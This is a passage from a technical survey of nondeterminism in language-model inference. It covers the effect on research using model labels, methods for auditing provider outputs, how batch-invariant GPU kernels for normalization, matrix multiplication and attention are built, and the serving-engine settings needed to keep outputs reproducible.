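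### When the outputs are research data

Economists and other social scientists now use language models to label texts and then analyse the labels statistically. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons why a label may change when a request is repeated: deliberate sampling, silent model updates, rounding and expert routing. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the first. The researchers conclude that results generally can't be reproduced exactly through a proprietary service, and that running an open model locally gives more control but the result still depends on the full hardware and software setup.

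Their example is the sentiment of corporate filings, which they follow through to the regressions that use it. A textbook case shows how such variation can affect a regression. Suppose a model's score equals a stable value with variance $\sigma^2$ plus random noise with variance $\tau^2$, and the researcher averages $r$ runs. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, the estimated slope shrinks on average by the factor

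$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2/r}.$$

If the noise has a fifth of the variance of the stable value, a single run understates the effect by 17 per cent and an average of five runs understates it by 4 per cent. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the runs share. In a particular sample, noise can also make an effect look larger. Kim's work on archival research in financial economics shows that measures from a single run can give unstable coefficients and spurious significance.

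Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard and advise researchers to treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) turns the same idea into a test of replication. It recommends that researchers report the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and date of access, and run the task several times. A replication then succeeds if its estimates fall within margins set beforehand, such as two standard deviations around the original mean performance, even if the labels don't match. This test suits a study of averages, but it can't establish whether a provider produced a particular output with the model it advertised.

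### Recording enough to recompute an output

A provider might save money by serving a compressed model under the original's name, or an operator might report less computation than its servers performed. An auditor can check a claimed output by running the model again. If reruns differ slightly even when the operator is honest, the auditor has to allow for some mismatch, and a dishonest operator can blame rounding for any deviation within that allowance.

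Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no allowance is necessary if the operator keeps the right records and the kernels use no floating-point atomic adds. The server can keep its ordinary fast kernels. The auditor needs the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the model is divided among GPUs, and the versions of all software, including any custom kernels. These rarely change while a server is running, but the batch size does change, so the operator records it as one integer for each pass through the model.

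Recording a single integer is enough only in simple cases. Cankaya notes that if a pass mixes prefill and decode, the record must also contain each request's phase and length. With some of the techniques described earlier, a result can also depend on the request's row, the lengths of the other texts or even their content, so the operator would have to keep the whole batch, an option Cankaya also mentions.

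### An emulator of GPU arithmetic

The auditor could rerun the recorded pass on the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU, to show that this hardware isn't essential. The program has to imitate four parts of the computation.

- **Tensor cores.** The emulator copies the way these circuits align and truncate products before adding them. For the A100, it uses a window 26 bits wide, adds the products as integers and cuts the total to FP32. Other GPU generations have their own profiles.
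- **Special functions.** GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with approximations that can be up to two steps away from the correctly rounded value. Cankaya ran these instructions on every possible input and stored the results. The table for exponentials takes 4 GB.
- **The order of additions.** The emulator follows the kernel's path through each long sum and rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU stores a result in that format. It also copies cases where NVIDIA's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.
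- **The choice of kernel.** The emulator looks this up in Cankaya's list of the kernels that cuBLAS selects for each matrix shape, which takes minutes to build for one model.

Recomputing an output with a different kernel from the one the service used can change the result. On an L40 GPU with 256 tokens, cuBLAS and NVIDIA's open-source CUTLASS kernels gave different values for 71 per cent of the outputs of one matrix multiplication.

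Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. For the feed-forward part of a layer, the emulator matched every intermediate value from A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs running CUTLASS kernels. For the attention part, it matched all 71 million values at a length of 4,000 tokens. It also reproduced complete passes through the model on an A100, at lengths of 32 and 250 tokens.

One mismatch remained, on the H100 at a length of 100 tokens. cuBLAS selected a proprietary kernel whose order of additions Cankaya had not worked out, and 37.9 per cent of one multiplication's outputs differed. Cankaya describes this as an edge case that disappears in longer texts, but it could matter more in practice, because a decode step for 100 concurrent requests gives that multiplication the same shape as a 100-token prompt.

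The emulator does not yet cover GPUs from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya read the code of one mixture-of-experts Qwen model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but has not yet extended the emulator to such models. The published tests vary the GPU and the length of the text, but do not include a reconstruction from the log of a busy server with requests joining and leaving the batch.

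Emulation is slow, so the auditor would check a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the auditor checks $k$ independent ones, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 sequences has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and sequences of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates that three modern server CPUs could do the basic arithmetic for such a sample in a day. Emulating the rounding would multiply the amount of computation by at least ten.

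However, Cankaya's 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64. If an operator falsified whole batches, the sample would contain only 50 independent records, and the chance of detection would fall to about 5 per cent. Restoring it to 96 per cent would require the auditor to check about 3,200 batches, which would take 64 times as much computation.

### Checks that tolerate rounding

Other researchers accept that an honest rerun will differ a little, and test whether the difference is larger than rounding can explain. In these methods, the auditor feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one prefill, which is much faster than generating the reply again token by token.

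*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from the output of the model's last hidden layer, the vector from which the model computes the logits. Once every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs less than small ones. A compact encoding reduces them to 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full vectors. The auditor recomputes the values and accepts the reply if no more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent and the differences in the fractions of the rest are small.

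In tests with different GPUs and attention kernels, honest reruns had at most 28 exponent mismatches. When Ong and colleagues secretly altered the prompt, there were at least 67, and when they used a different model, there were at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but they chose the thresholds after studying the same error statistics, so the result is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on new models and hardware. They also report that the margin between FP8 and BF16 computation is small. Their check covers the model's internal values but not the choice of tokens, so it can't prove that the provider sampled the text correctly.

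Karvonen and colleagues check the tokens themselves. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the auditor share the sampling seed and therefore the random numbers $G_i$ that the sampler adds to the logits. If the provider reports token $c$ where the auditor's computation gives token $v$, the score for that position is

$$\delta = (z_v + T G_v) - (z_c + T G_c).$$

Here $z$ is the auditor's logit and $T$ is the temperature. The score is zero when the tokens agree, as more than 98 per cent did in honest runs. It is small and positive when rounding has reversed a near tie, and large when the model was very unlikely to have produced the token with that seed. The auditor averages many scores and compares the average with that from runs known to be honest.

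A single reply can be too short for this test, because a slightly altered model often produces the same token more than 95 per cent of the time. On three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, it took about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, and usually 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a KV cache compressed to FP8. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the simple average could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough.

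A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, and it needs 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, however, it does not check the sampling.

All these methods require deciding which differences to accept as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face library differed from vLLM about as much as an FP8 cache did, although neither library was misconfigured. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline. Including them would have made real compression harder to detect.

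### Exact re-execution

With a batch-invariant engine, the auditor can run the request once on the same type of GPU and software and require every bit to match, so there is no threshold to choose. The auditor can then compare cryptographic hashes, short codes that change completely if any bit of their input changes, instead of large sets of internal values. Hashes don't work for methods that tolerate small differences, because they show only whether two results differ, not by how much.

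*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on this principle, in which independent parties rerun a disputed request and compare the outputs. A single differing bit would make an honest party look dishonest, so the scheme depends on the engine reproducing outputs exactly. Qin and colleagues provide unusually strong assurance for their own engine, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that batch size, cached text and scheduling do not change the order of operations used to compute a request's logits.

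| Method | What the provider supplies | What counts as a match | Checks sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Differences below fixed thresholds | No |
| Token-DiFR | The text and the seed | An average score within the honest range | Yes |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed internal values | A distance within the honest range | No |
| Recomputation from batch records | Batch sizes, and sometimes lengths or whole batches | Identical bits | Yes, if the seed is known |
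| Rerun on a batch-invariant engine | The seed and a fixed hardware and software setup | Identical bits | Yes |

Karvonen and colleagues agree that checking is simple when both sides use the same batch-invariant setup. They expect that statistical tests will still be needed, because providers use different GPUs and custom kernels, and customers may want to compare providers.

Batch invariance also removes information that some auditors want. If a request gives the same bits in every batch, they can't tell from its output whether the server was processing unreported requests at the same time. Cankaya therefore suggests that an operator under inspection might have to use kernels that aren't batch-invariant, so that recomputing with a falsely reported batch size gives a different result. Even then, some false reports would pass, because different batch sizes sometimes give identical outputs.

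## How batch-invariant kernels are built

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. The order may still depend on the model's dimensions and on the length of the request so far, because other users' requests change neither. Thinking Machines points out that a kernel can use different strategies for sums of different lengths. For example, it could add 4,096 numbers in one pattern and 8,192 in another, as long as it uses the same pattern for a given length however busy the server is.

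Zhao and colleagues apply this rule to the four-number sum described earlier, which a standard kernel computes as $(a+b)+(c+d)$ for one row and as $((a+b)+c)+d$ for four rows. Their invariant kernel uses $(a+b)+(c+d)$ for both. This takes an extra step with four rows, while a kernel that never split rows would leave one core idle with a single row. They conclude that an invariant kernel can't be ideal for both row counts.

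The rule fixes the order of the additions, but not which core performs them. With four rows, a single core could compute $a+b$, then $c+d$, and then add the two subtotals, and it would get the same bits as two cores working on half a row each. Some of the faster designs below rely on this.

Many of a model's operations need no change. Pointwise operations, such as adding two vectors entry by entry, contain no long sums, and Thinking Machines treats them as invariant. (Some are not invariant on CPUs, where some kernels process part of an array with vector instructions and the rest without, and the two methods don't always round the same way.) On a single GPU, that leaves three operations with reductions: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

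### RMSNorm

RMSNorm rescales the vector of numbers that represents a token, so that its entries have a typical size of about 1. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and learned weights $w$, it computes

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The only reduction is the sum of squares, which runs along a single token's row.

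The standard design gives each row to one core. If there are more rows than cores, each core processes several rows in turn. Going from 200 rows to 2,000 gives each core more rows to process but does not change the order of additions within a row, so this design is already batch-invariant.

When there are fewer rows than cores, some cores sit idle. One user's decode step has a single row, so on a GPU with 132 cores, 131 are unused. To speed this up, a programmer would split the row, perhaps having four cores each sum 1,024 of its 4,096 squares and then combining the subtotals. The same row would then get a different sum of squares in a small batch than in a large one. That sum is in the denominator of every $y_i$, so the difference rescales the whole row, although rounding to BF16 removes most of the effect.

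The easiest fix is to leave some cores idle rather than split rows across them. Thinking Machines considers this reasonable because a kernel with so few rows finishes quickly anyway. If leaving cores idle is too slow, the kernel can split every row the same way at every batch size, though it then does some unnecessary work in large batches.

vLLM's source code takes the easy option. One group of threads handles each row, reads it in chunks, adds the squares in FP32, and converts only the final values back to the model's number format. The kernel for the logarithm of the softmax follows the same plan with chunks of 1,024 entries. It first finds the largest entry in the row, which involves no rounding and so gives the same answer in any order. Only the sum of exponentials that follows needs a fixed order.

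### Matrix multiplication

In a model's matrix multiplications, the output has one row per token in the pass and one column per output feature. Each entry is a sum of $K$ products, where $K$ is the length of the input vectors. Libraries adapt to the number of rows by changing the tiles or the tensor-core instruction, or by dividing the sums with split-K or stream-K.

Thinking Machines compiles a single kernel configuration and uses it for every shape, so the tile size, the tensor-core instruction and the step along the sum never change. vLLM's source code contains such a kernel, with one configuration for each number format.

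| Format | Rows per tile | Columns per tile | Products added per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| FP16 | 128 | 256 | 64 |
| FP32 | 128 | 128 | 32 |

In BF16, the kernel always computes a sum of 4,096 products in 64 consecutive steps. It keeps the running totals in FP32 and rounds them to BF16 once, at the end. Each core works through a list of tiles. A GPU with more cores would assign the tiles differently, but each sum would still go through the same 64 steps.

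The inefficiency is easiest to see in a decode step for one user. The output has one row but the tile has 128, so the kernel fills the other 127 with copies of the first row and discards their results. A layer with 4,096 output features also has only 32 tiles, whether the batch contains 1 request or 128, so 100 of an H100's 132 cores stay idle.

Thinking Machines argues that a language model can usually do without Split-K, because Split-K helps most when the output has both few rows and few columns, and a language model's layers are wide. A layer with 14,336 output features, for instance, is 112 tiles across. The Thinking Machines kernel was about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS, with large slowdowns at very small batch sizes.

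At larger sizes, its speed followed a sawtooth pattern for two reasons. First, a batch of 129 rows needs a second row of tiles that is almost empty. Second, if there are 133 tiles for 132 cores, the last tile runs in a second round while the other cores wait, an effect called wave quantization. Libraries normally reduce both effects by changing the tile size, which a kernel with one configuration cannot do.

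### Keeping the library, or keeping split-K

vLLM's source code also contains a less drastic approach, which keeps cuBLAS and switches off split-K. A comment in the code names split-K as the only source of batch dependence on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Split-K needs scratch memory for its partial sums, so vLLM sets the library's scratch memory to almost nothing. On the newer B200 this was not enough with the PyTorch version of the time, because the library switched to a separate matrix-vector kernel for a batch of one. There, vLLM replaced the multiplication with its own fixed-tile kernel.

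The comment about Hopper conflicts with the statement in *DeepSeek-V4*, quoted earlier, that cuBLAS can't be batch-invariant. Both claims come from engineers who can't read the library's source code, and NVIDIA can change how cuBLAS selects kernels in any release. An engine that uses its own kernels avoids this risk. In deterministic mode, the version of vLLM that Xin and colleagues tested in 2026 uses its own kernels, which are written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs.

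Split-K itself can be made batch-invariant if the batch has no influence on where the sum is divided. ReproFuse, a set of kernels that Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe, works this way. It divides a sum of $K$ products into $S$ consecutive segments, where $S$ depends only on $K$. One program adds up each segment in sequence and stores the subtotal $P_s$. A second kernel then adds the subtotals in ascending order:

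$$y = ((P_1 + P_2) + P_3) + \dots + P_S.$$

Many cores can therefore work on one user's decode step without atomic adds. On three types of GPU, Cooper and colleagues compared the result for the first row of a batch with the result for the same row run alone. The results matched bit for bit at every batch size they tried, up to 64.

ReproFuse limits its first configuration to 64 rows because it has a second one for larger inputs, such as prompts. Its invariance holds only up to that limit. If another user's long prompt joined the same pass and raised the number of rows above 64, a request decoding under the first configuration would move to the second, and the bits of its results could change. An engine could prevent this by never mixing prompts and decode steps in the same pass.

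vLLM uses a fixed split for LoRA adapters, small extra matrices that adapt a shared model to a particular task. An adapter first compresses each token's long vector into a few numbers, which takes long sums but produces very few outputs. Without splitting, most cores would be idle. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page, the batch-invariant mode cuts each of these sums into eight fixed chunks and adds the chunks in a fixed order, where the ordinary kernel uses atomic adds.

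Programmers often set values such as $S$ with an autotuner, which times several configurations on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it selected the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the result for one of the nine, because some configurations ran at such similar speeds that timing noise affected which one measured fastest. A server that reruns the search at every start could therefore produce different bits after a restart, even with the same batches. ReproFuse fixes its configurations when the kernels are compiled.

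ReproFuse also gives the same bits on different GPUs, which batch invariance doesn't require. Tensor cores round differently from one GPU generation to the next, so ReproFuse instead uses ordinary FP32 instructions, whose results the international floating-point standard defines exactly. In seven test multiplications, the results matched bit for bit on all three types of GPU. The kernels replace only the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers, so attention and normalization could still give different results.

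The simplest way to satisfy the rule is to use one configuration for all shapes. Tile settings can also vary with batch size if a different tile changes only which core computes an output, and each sum still goes through the same steps in the same order. By late 2026, vLLM's batch-invariant mode again allowed this variation for BF16 models on several recent NVIDIA GPUs. An engineer has to measure whether two configurations agree, which the next section discusses as part of choosing among kernels.

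### Attention and the boundary between old and new tokens

Attention is harder to make invariant because its sums run over the tokens of the text, and the engine may process the same text in different pieces. For one token, a layer compares a query vector with the key of every token up to that point and obtains a score $s_j$ for each. The output is an average of the value vectors $v_j$, weighted by the exponentials of the scores:

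$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The kernel reads the keys and values in blocks. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, it subtracts the largest score found so far from each score, and rescales its running sums whenever it finds a larger one. Moving the boundary between two blocks can therefore change the rounding, because it regroups the additions and changes when the kernel rescales.

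FlashAttention-2, an earlier version of the attention kernel discussed above, assigns each core a group of queries, and the core reads all the keys and values those queries need. Each sum is computed on one core, so the number of requests in the batch doesn't affect the result. But a request's result can still depend on how much of its text is in the KV cache. According to Thinking Machines, the additions for the 1,000th token of a text must follow the same order whether the engine prefills all 1,000 tokens at once or decodes that token with the other 999 already in the cache.

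A kernel breaks this requirement if it reads the cached entries first and then starts a new block for the new ones. vLLM's Triton attention kernel did this when Thinking Machines examined it in 2025. Suppose each block holds 32 entries, and there are 80 cached entries and 48 new ones. The cached entries take up three blocks and the new ones two, with the last block of each group half full, for a total of five. If all 128 entries were new, they would fill four blocks.

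| Cached entries | New entries | Blocks, reading the two parts separately | Blocks, reading one continuous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 32, 32, 32, 32 |
| 80 | 48 | 32, 32, 16, then 32, 16 | 32, 32, 32, 32 |
| 127 | 1 | 32, 32, 32, 31, then 1 | 32, 32, 32, 32 |

The last row is an ordinary decode step. With the separate method, even a request that runs alone could get different bits depending on whether the engine decoded a token or recomputed it in a prefill.

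The fix is to write the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts. The kernel then always reads one continuous list, so its block boundaries fall in the same places whatever the cache held beforehand.

### A fixed split size

This is enough for prefill but too slow for decode. In a decode step, each request has only one query. If the model stores keys and values for eight heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), one request provides only eight pieces of work for 132 cores, and each piece takes a long time when the text is long. Idle cores in small batches are acceptable for RMSNorm and matrix multiplication, but Thinking Machines argues that they aren't for attention, because a single request with a very long cache could hold up the whole step.

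With split-KV, each core $c$ finds the largest score $m_c$ in its share of the stored entries and computes two sums relative to it:

$$\ell_c = \sum_{j \in c} e^{s_j - m_c}, \qquad a_c = \sum_{j \in c} e^{s_j - m_c}\, v_j.$$

With $m$ as the largest of all the $m_c$, a final step merges the shares:

$$o = \frac{\sum_c e^{m_c - m}\, a_c}{\sum_c e^{m_c - m}\, \ell_c}.$$

Because of rounding, the way a kernel divides the entries can change the result, so the division has to be identical every time. The usual kernels calculate how many cores need work and divide the entries evenly among them, for instance 1,000 entries into four shares of 250. FlashInfer, a widely used library of attention kernels, picks the largest split size that still keeps all the cores busy. In both cases, the boundaries depend partly on the batch.

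Using four splits in every batch would remove the influence of the other requests, but the split boundaries would still depend on how many of the request's own tokens the engine processes together. If it decodes token 1,000 alone, there are 1,000 entries and each split covers 250. If it processes token 1,000 in the same pass as the next 200 tokens, there are 1,200 entries and each split covers 300. Token 1,000 does not use the 200 entries that come after it, but the splits now divide the first 1,000 entries at different points.

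| Rule | Token 1,000 processed alone | Token 1,000 processed with the next 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always four splits | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 300, 300, 300, 100 |
| Splits of 256 entries | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

The numbers are the entries that token 1,000 uses from each split. Thinking Machines therefore fixes the size of the splits and lets the number of splits vary. With a size of 256, the boundaries fall after entries 256, 512, 768 and so on in every text. As a text grows, only the last split changes. This design needed changes inside PyTorch's FlexAttention kernel, and the code Thinking Machines released with its post did not yet include them.

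SGLang adopted the idea within weeks. Its deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), fixes the split size when it uses FlashInfer or SGLang's Triton kernels. With a split size of 2,048, for example, a text of 6,000 tokens is always split into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens. With FlashAttention-3, the mode sets the number of splits to one, so no text is divided among cores.

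LMSYS tested deterministic mode by running prompts of different lengths, all taken from the same long text, in random batches. Over 50 trials with Qwen3-8B in normal mode, the prompt that used the first 2,048 tokens produced 18 different outputs with FlashInfer, 10 with FlashAttention-3 and 13 with Triton. In deterministic mode, it produced only one output with each. The tests compared text rather than log probabilities, so they could have missed differences too small to change a token.

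The single-split option is simple, but it is slowest when splitting would help most. In a post on Tencent's attention kernels, vLLM (2026) describes how a fixed schedule leaves cores assigned to short requests idle while the longest request in a mixed batch finishes. A fixed split size helps because longer texts get more splits. With 256 entries per split, a text of 12,000 entries gets 47 splits and a text of 1,000 gets four. But the kernel still can't switch to larger splits when the batch is big enough to keep every core busy without small ones, so it computes and merges partial results for no benefit.

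Xin and colleagues rebuilt FlashAttention-3 for their system Detent so that it keeps split-KV but fixes the split size. An operator can choose a size that suits the expected traffic, as long as the size doesn't change while the server is running.

### DeepSeek-V4's pair of attention kernels

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, with kernels designed from the start to be batch-invariant. According to its technical report, DeepSeek wanted pretraining, later training and inference to agree bit for bit, which also makes errors easier to trace.

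For attention, *DeepSeek-V4* rules out split-KV altogether. This is stricter than necessary, since split-KV with a fixed split size is also batch-invariant, but a kernel that gives each text to one core avoids merging partial results. Its weakness is wave quantization. If 132 cores process 140 texts of equal length, each core takes one text in the first round, and the remaining eight texts need a second round that takes just as long and leaves 124 cores idle.

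DeepSeek solves this with two kernels. The first processes each text on a single core and runs in the rounds that occupy every core. The second splits each text across several cores and runs in the last, partly filled round. In the example, the eight remaining texts would be spread over many more cores and finish sooner.

The batch now determines which kernel processes a text. The same request might fall into a full round one time and the last round another, so the two kernels must return exactly the same bits. DeepSeek therefore designed the second kernel to add in the same order as the first. In the four-number example, if the first kernel computes $((a+b)+c)+d$ on one core, the second can't have one core add $a+b$ and another add $c+d$. Either the second kernel's cores must pass on the individual terms to be added one at a time, or the first kernel must also use the order $(a+b)+(c+d)$.

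Cooperating cores have to exchange intermediate results, which would be slow through the GPU's main memory. The second kernel uses distributed shared memory, which lets the cores in a group access one another's fast on-chip memory directly. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead of its invariant decoding negligible.

For matrix multiplication, the company replaced cuBLAS throughout with DeepGEMM, its own open-source library. It dropped split-K "in most scenarios" and optimized the remaining kernels. According to the report, they then matched or beat ordinary split-K in most of the important cases.

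DeepSeek kept split-K for one small multiplication. In a design called *m*HC, V4 carries several parallel copies of each token's hidden state from layer to layer, and this multiplication computes the weights each layer uses to mix them. It has only 24 output features, but each is a sum over all the copies joined end to end. With tiles 128 columns wide, up to 128 tokens would fit into a single tile, and without split-K one core would have to do all the work. The kernel writes out each partial sum separately, and another kernel adds them in a fixed order.

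The report presents this as a way to make the multiplication deterministic. For the multiplication to be batch-invariant as well, it must split the sums at the same points for every batch size, as ReproFuse and vLLM's LoRA kernel do.

Two kernels written with the same order of operations can still give different results if a compiler rearranges their arithmetic, for instance by merging a multiplication with an addition. DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in a language called TileLang. It set the TileLang compiler to avoid approximate mathematical functions unless a programmer asks for them, and to simplify formulas by the same rules as NVIDIA's compiler. Programmers can also specify how data is laid out, which keeps the order of additions the same as in a handwritten kernel. The developers can then check that a new kernel matches the handwritten one bit for bit.

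### Kernels written by AI agents

Language models now write GPU kernels. An AI agent proposes a kernel, runs it, reads the results and tries again, often for dozens of rounds. The usual tests check whether the kernel is fast and whether its output matches a reference to within a tolerance. They miss batch dependence because a difference in the last bit is well within the tolerance. The speed test may even encourage batch dependence, since adapting to the batch is a good way to make a kernel faster.

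The 19 batch-dependent kernels that Bao and colleagues found were concentrated in the operations that human programmers also find hardest. At least half of the ordinary attention kernels were batch-dependent, as were a smaller share of the kernels for linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. The researchers confirmed no violations in other types of kernel, such as those for mixtures of experts, but they did find risky patterns in the code.

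They built BIEvolve to enforce invariance. It adds two checks to an existing agent. One reads the source code before the kernel runs. It uses a list of quantities that depend on the batch, such as the number of requests or the total number of cached pages, and a list of values that must not depend on them, such as the number of splits. It then traces how each value on the second list is computed. In the attention kernel whose formula appeared earlier, it could trace the number of splits back to the batch size and reject the kernel.

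The other check runs the kernel on one input alone, then on several larger batches with the same input in first position, and compares the outputs for that input bit for bit. BIEvolve applies this check after the ordinary correctness test and before measuring speed, so an agent gets no credit for a fast kernel that fails it. After each rejection, the agent receives a description of the problem, which it can use in its next attempt.

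Bao and colleagues tested BIEvolve with three agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each agent worked on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, with and without the checks. The table covers the kernels that passed the ordinary correctness test. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Invariant without the checks | Invariant with the checks | Speedup kept |
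|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 28 of 37 | 37 of 38 | 86.4% |
| Iterative Agent | 18 of 37 | 33 of 37 | 87.7% |
| Evolve Agent | 29 of 37 | 33 of 37 | 102.0% |

Overall, the share of invariant kernels rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the kernels kept 91.8 per cent of their average speedup over the reference programs. The restriction can't itself make kernels faster, since an agent without the checks could write the same kernel, so the Evolve Agent's 102 per cent probably reflects chance differences between two searches. Chance may have affected the other two figures by a similar amount. On tasks where the unrestricted agent had broken invariance, the kernels kept 86.0 per cent of their speedup, compared with 95.7 per cent on the other tasks, which suggests that some of the original speed came from adapting to the batch.

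In these results, "invariant" means that the researchers found no violation. In a separate experiment, they estimated how much a check can miss by applying each one to 100 kernels with confirmed violations and 100 without.

| Check | Violations detected | Sound kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 83 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Running the kernel in different batches | 55 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
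| Both | 92 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Tests that ran the kernel missed 45 violations because they covered only a few batches. For example, the attention kernel discussed earlier splits a text only if the requests in the batch average at least four pages in the cache. In a test with shorter texts, it would not split them at any batch size, and the test would find nothing wrong.

Reading the code finds such a dependence without needing the right test input, but it has limits. It doesn't show how a closed library or an autotuner selects a kernel, it can trace calculations across several files only to a limited extent, and it relies on names in the code to identify the critical values. Of the 100 violations, nine were found only by running the kernel, and both checks missed eight.

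## What the rest of the serving engine must hold fixed

An engine can use only batch-invariant kernels and still give a request different bits in different batches. Suppose that, for the four-number sum used earlier, the engine has a sequential kernel that always computes $((a+b)+c)+d$ and a splitting kernel that always computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. Each kernel is batch-invariant, but if the engine runs the splitting kernel for small batches and the sequential kernel for large ones, the total depends on the batch size.

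Xin and colleagues therefore state the requirement in two parts:

$$\text{invariant kernels} \;\wedge\; \text{invariant selection} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{invariant engine}.$$

Selection means choosing a kernel and its parameters, such as the tile width or the number of splits. The rule assumes that each request's output depends mathematically only on its own input, which rules out the expert capacity limits and shared FP8 scales described earlier.

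The batch can also affect the result when the engine sets how many of a request's tokens go into each pass and when it picks each new token from the logits.

### Cutting a request into passes

The values computed for a token must be bitwise identical whether the engine prefills it with the rest of the text or decodes it alone. Batch invariance requires this because how the engine splits a text into passes depends on load, free memory and earlier requests.

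In chunked prefill, the engine limits the number of tokens per pass and splits a long prompt across several passes. LMSYS gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each and a limit of 8,192. By default, SGLang fills the pass with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention works in blocks of 2,048 tokens, this cuts the second prompt 144 tokens past a block boundary, and where the cut falls depends on the length of the first prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode moves the cut back to a multiple of the block size, so it processes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves room for 144 tokens unused. A shorter first prompt could still move the cut to 4,096, but no cut falls inside a block.

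In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that batch-invariant kernels did not always reproduce vLLM's outputs when GPU memory was tight, even on a single GPU. They attribute this to the engine's scheduling, including chunked prefill, which users of that version could not switch off. For one large model, they had to run requests one at a time.

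Keys and values reused through prefix caching must have the same bits as freshly computed ones. If memory runs out, the engine may also discard the keys and values of a half-finished answer and later recompute them in one prefill, though it first computed them token by token during decoding.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The logits for a token must therefore be the same whether the large model processes it alone or together with its successors. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test of this requirement. One engine checks four tokens per pass and another decodes one at a time. With batch invariance on and greedy decoding, both should produce the same text. The test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs and passed on other hardware. The post's title calls this a batch invariance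 failure, although vLLM's developers also suspected a scheduling bug.

### Sums across GPUs, experts and number scales

An all-reduce must add the GPUs' partial results in the same order for every element, regardless of message size or the request's row in the batch. With two GPUs the order doesn't matter, because $a+b$ and $b+a$ round to the same value. LMSYS reported in September 2025 that SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs but needed changes to work on more.

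vLLM's documentation warns of a remaining gap. If the data in an all-reduce is not a multiple of 16 bytes, the engine may switch between two all-reduce implementations as the batch size changes. Take a model whose tokens are vectors of 4,100 numbers in BF16. One token takes 8,200 bytes, which is not a multiple of 16, but two tokens take 16,400, which is. All the models that vLLM has validated avoid the problem because their vectors have suitable lengths.

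In a mixture-of-experts model, the engine must not choose kernel settings based on the number of tokens in the batch, unless all the settings it might choose produce bitwise identical results. For models with quantized activations, the engine needs a separate scale for each token or scales set in advance.

The sampler's random numbers may depend on the request's seed and the position in the text, but not on the request's slot in the batch. PyTorch's usual sampling function does not meet this condition, so SGLang computes its random numbers with a hash function that takes the seed as input. The batch can still affect sampling, however. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. This is probably because the engine picks one sampling routine for the whole batch, but the tests did not establish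 the cause. Xin and colleagues' own system avoids the problem by accepting only seeded temperature sampling.

### What the deterministic modes fix

vLLM and SGLang each have a switch that applies most of these rules together. Xin and colleagues list what it changed in vLLM 0.26.0 and in a 2026 development version of SGLang.

| Operation | Standard settings | SGLang, deterministic | vLLM, deterministic |
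|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS picks a kernel by shape | Batch-invariant kernels, partly from DeepGEMM | Own Triton kernel for linear layers; cuBLAS without split-K elsewhere |
| FlashAttention-3 | Number of splits depends on the batch | One split | One split |
| All-reduce | Algorithm depends on message size | One tree algorithm | One tree algorithm |
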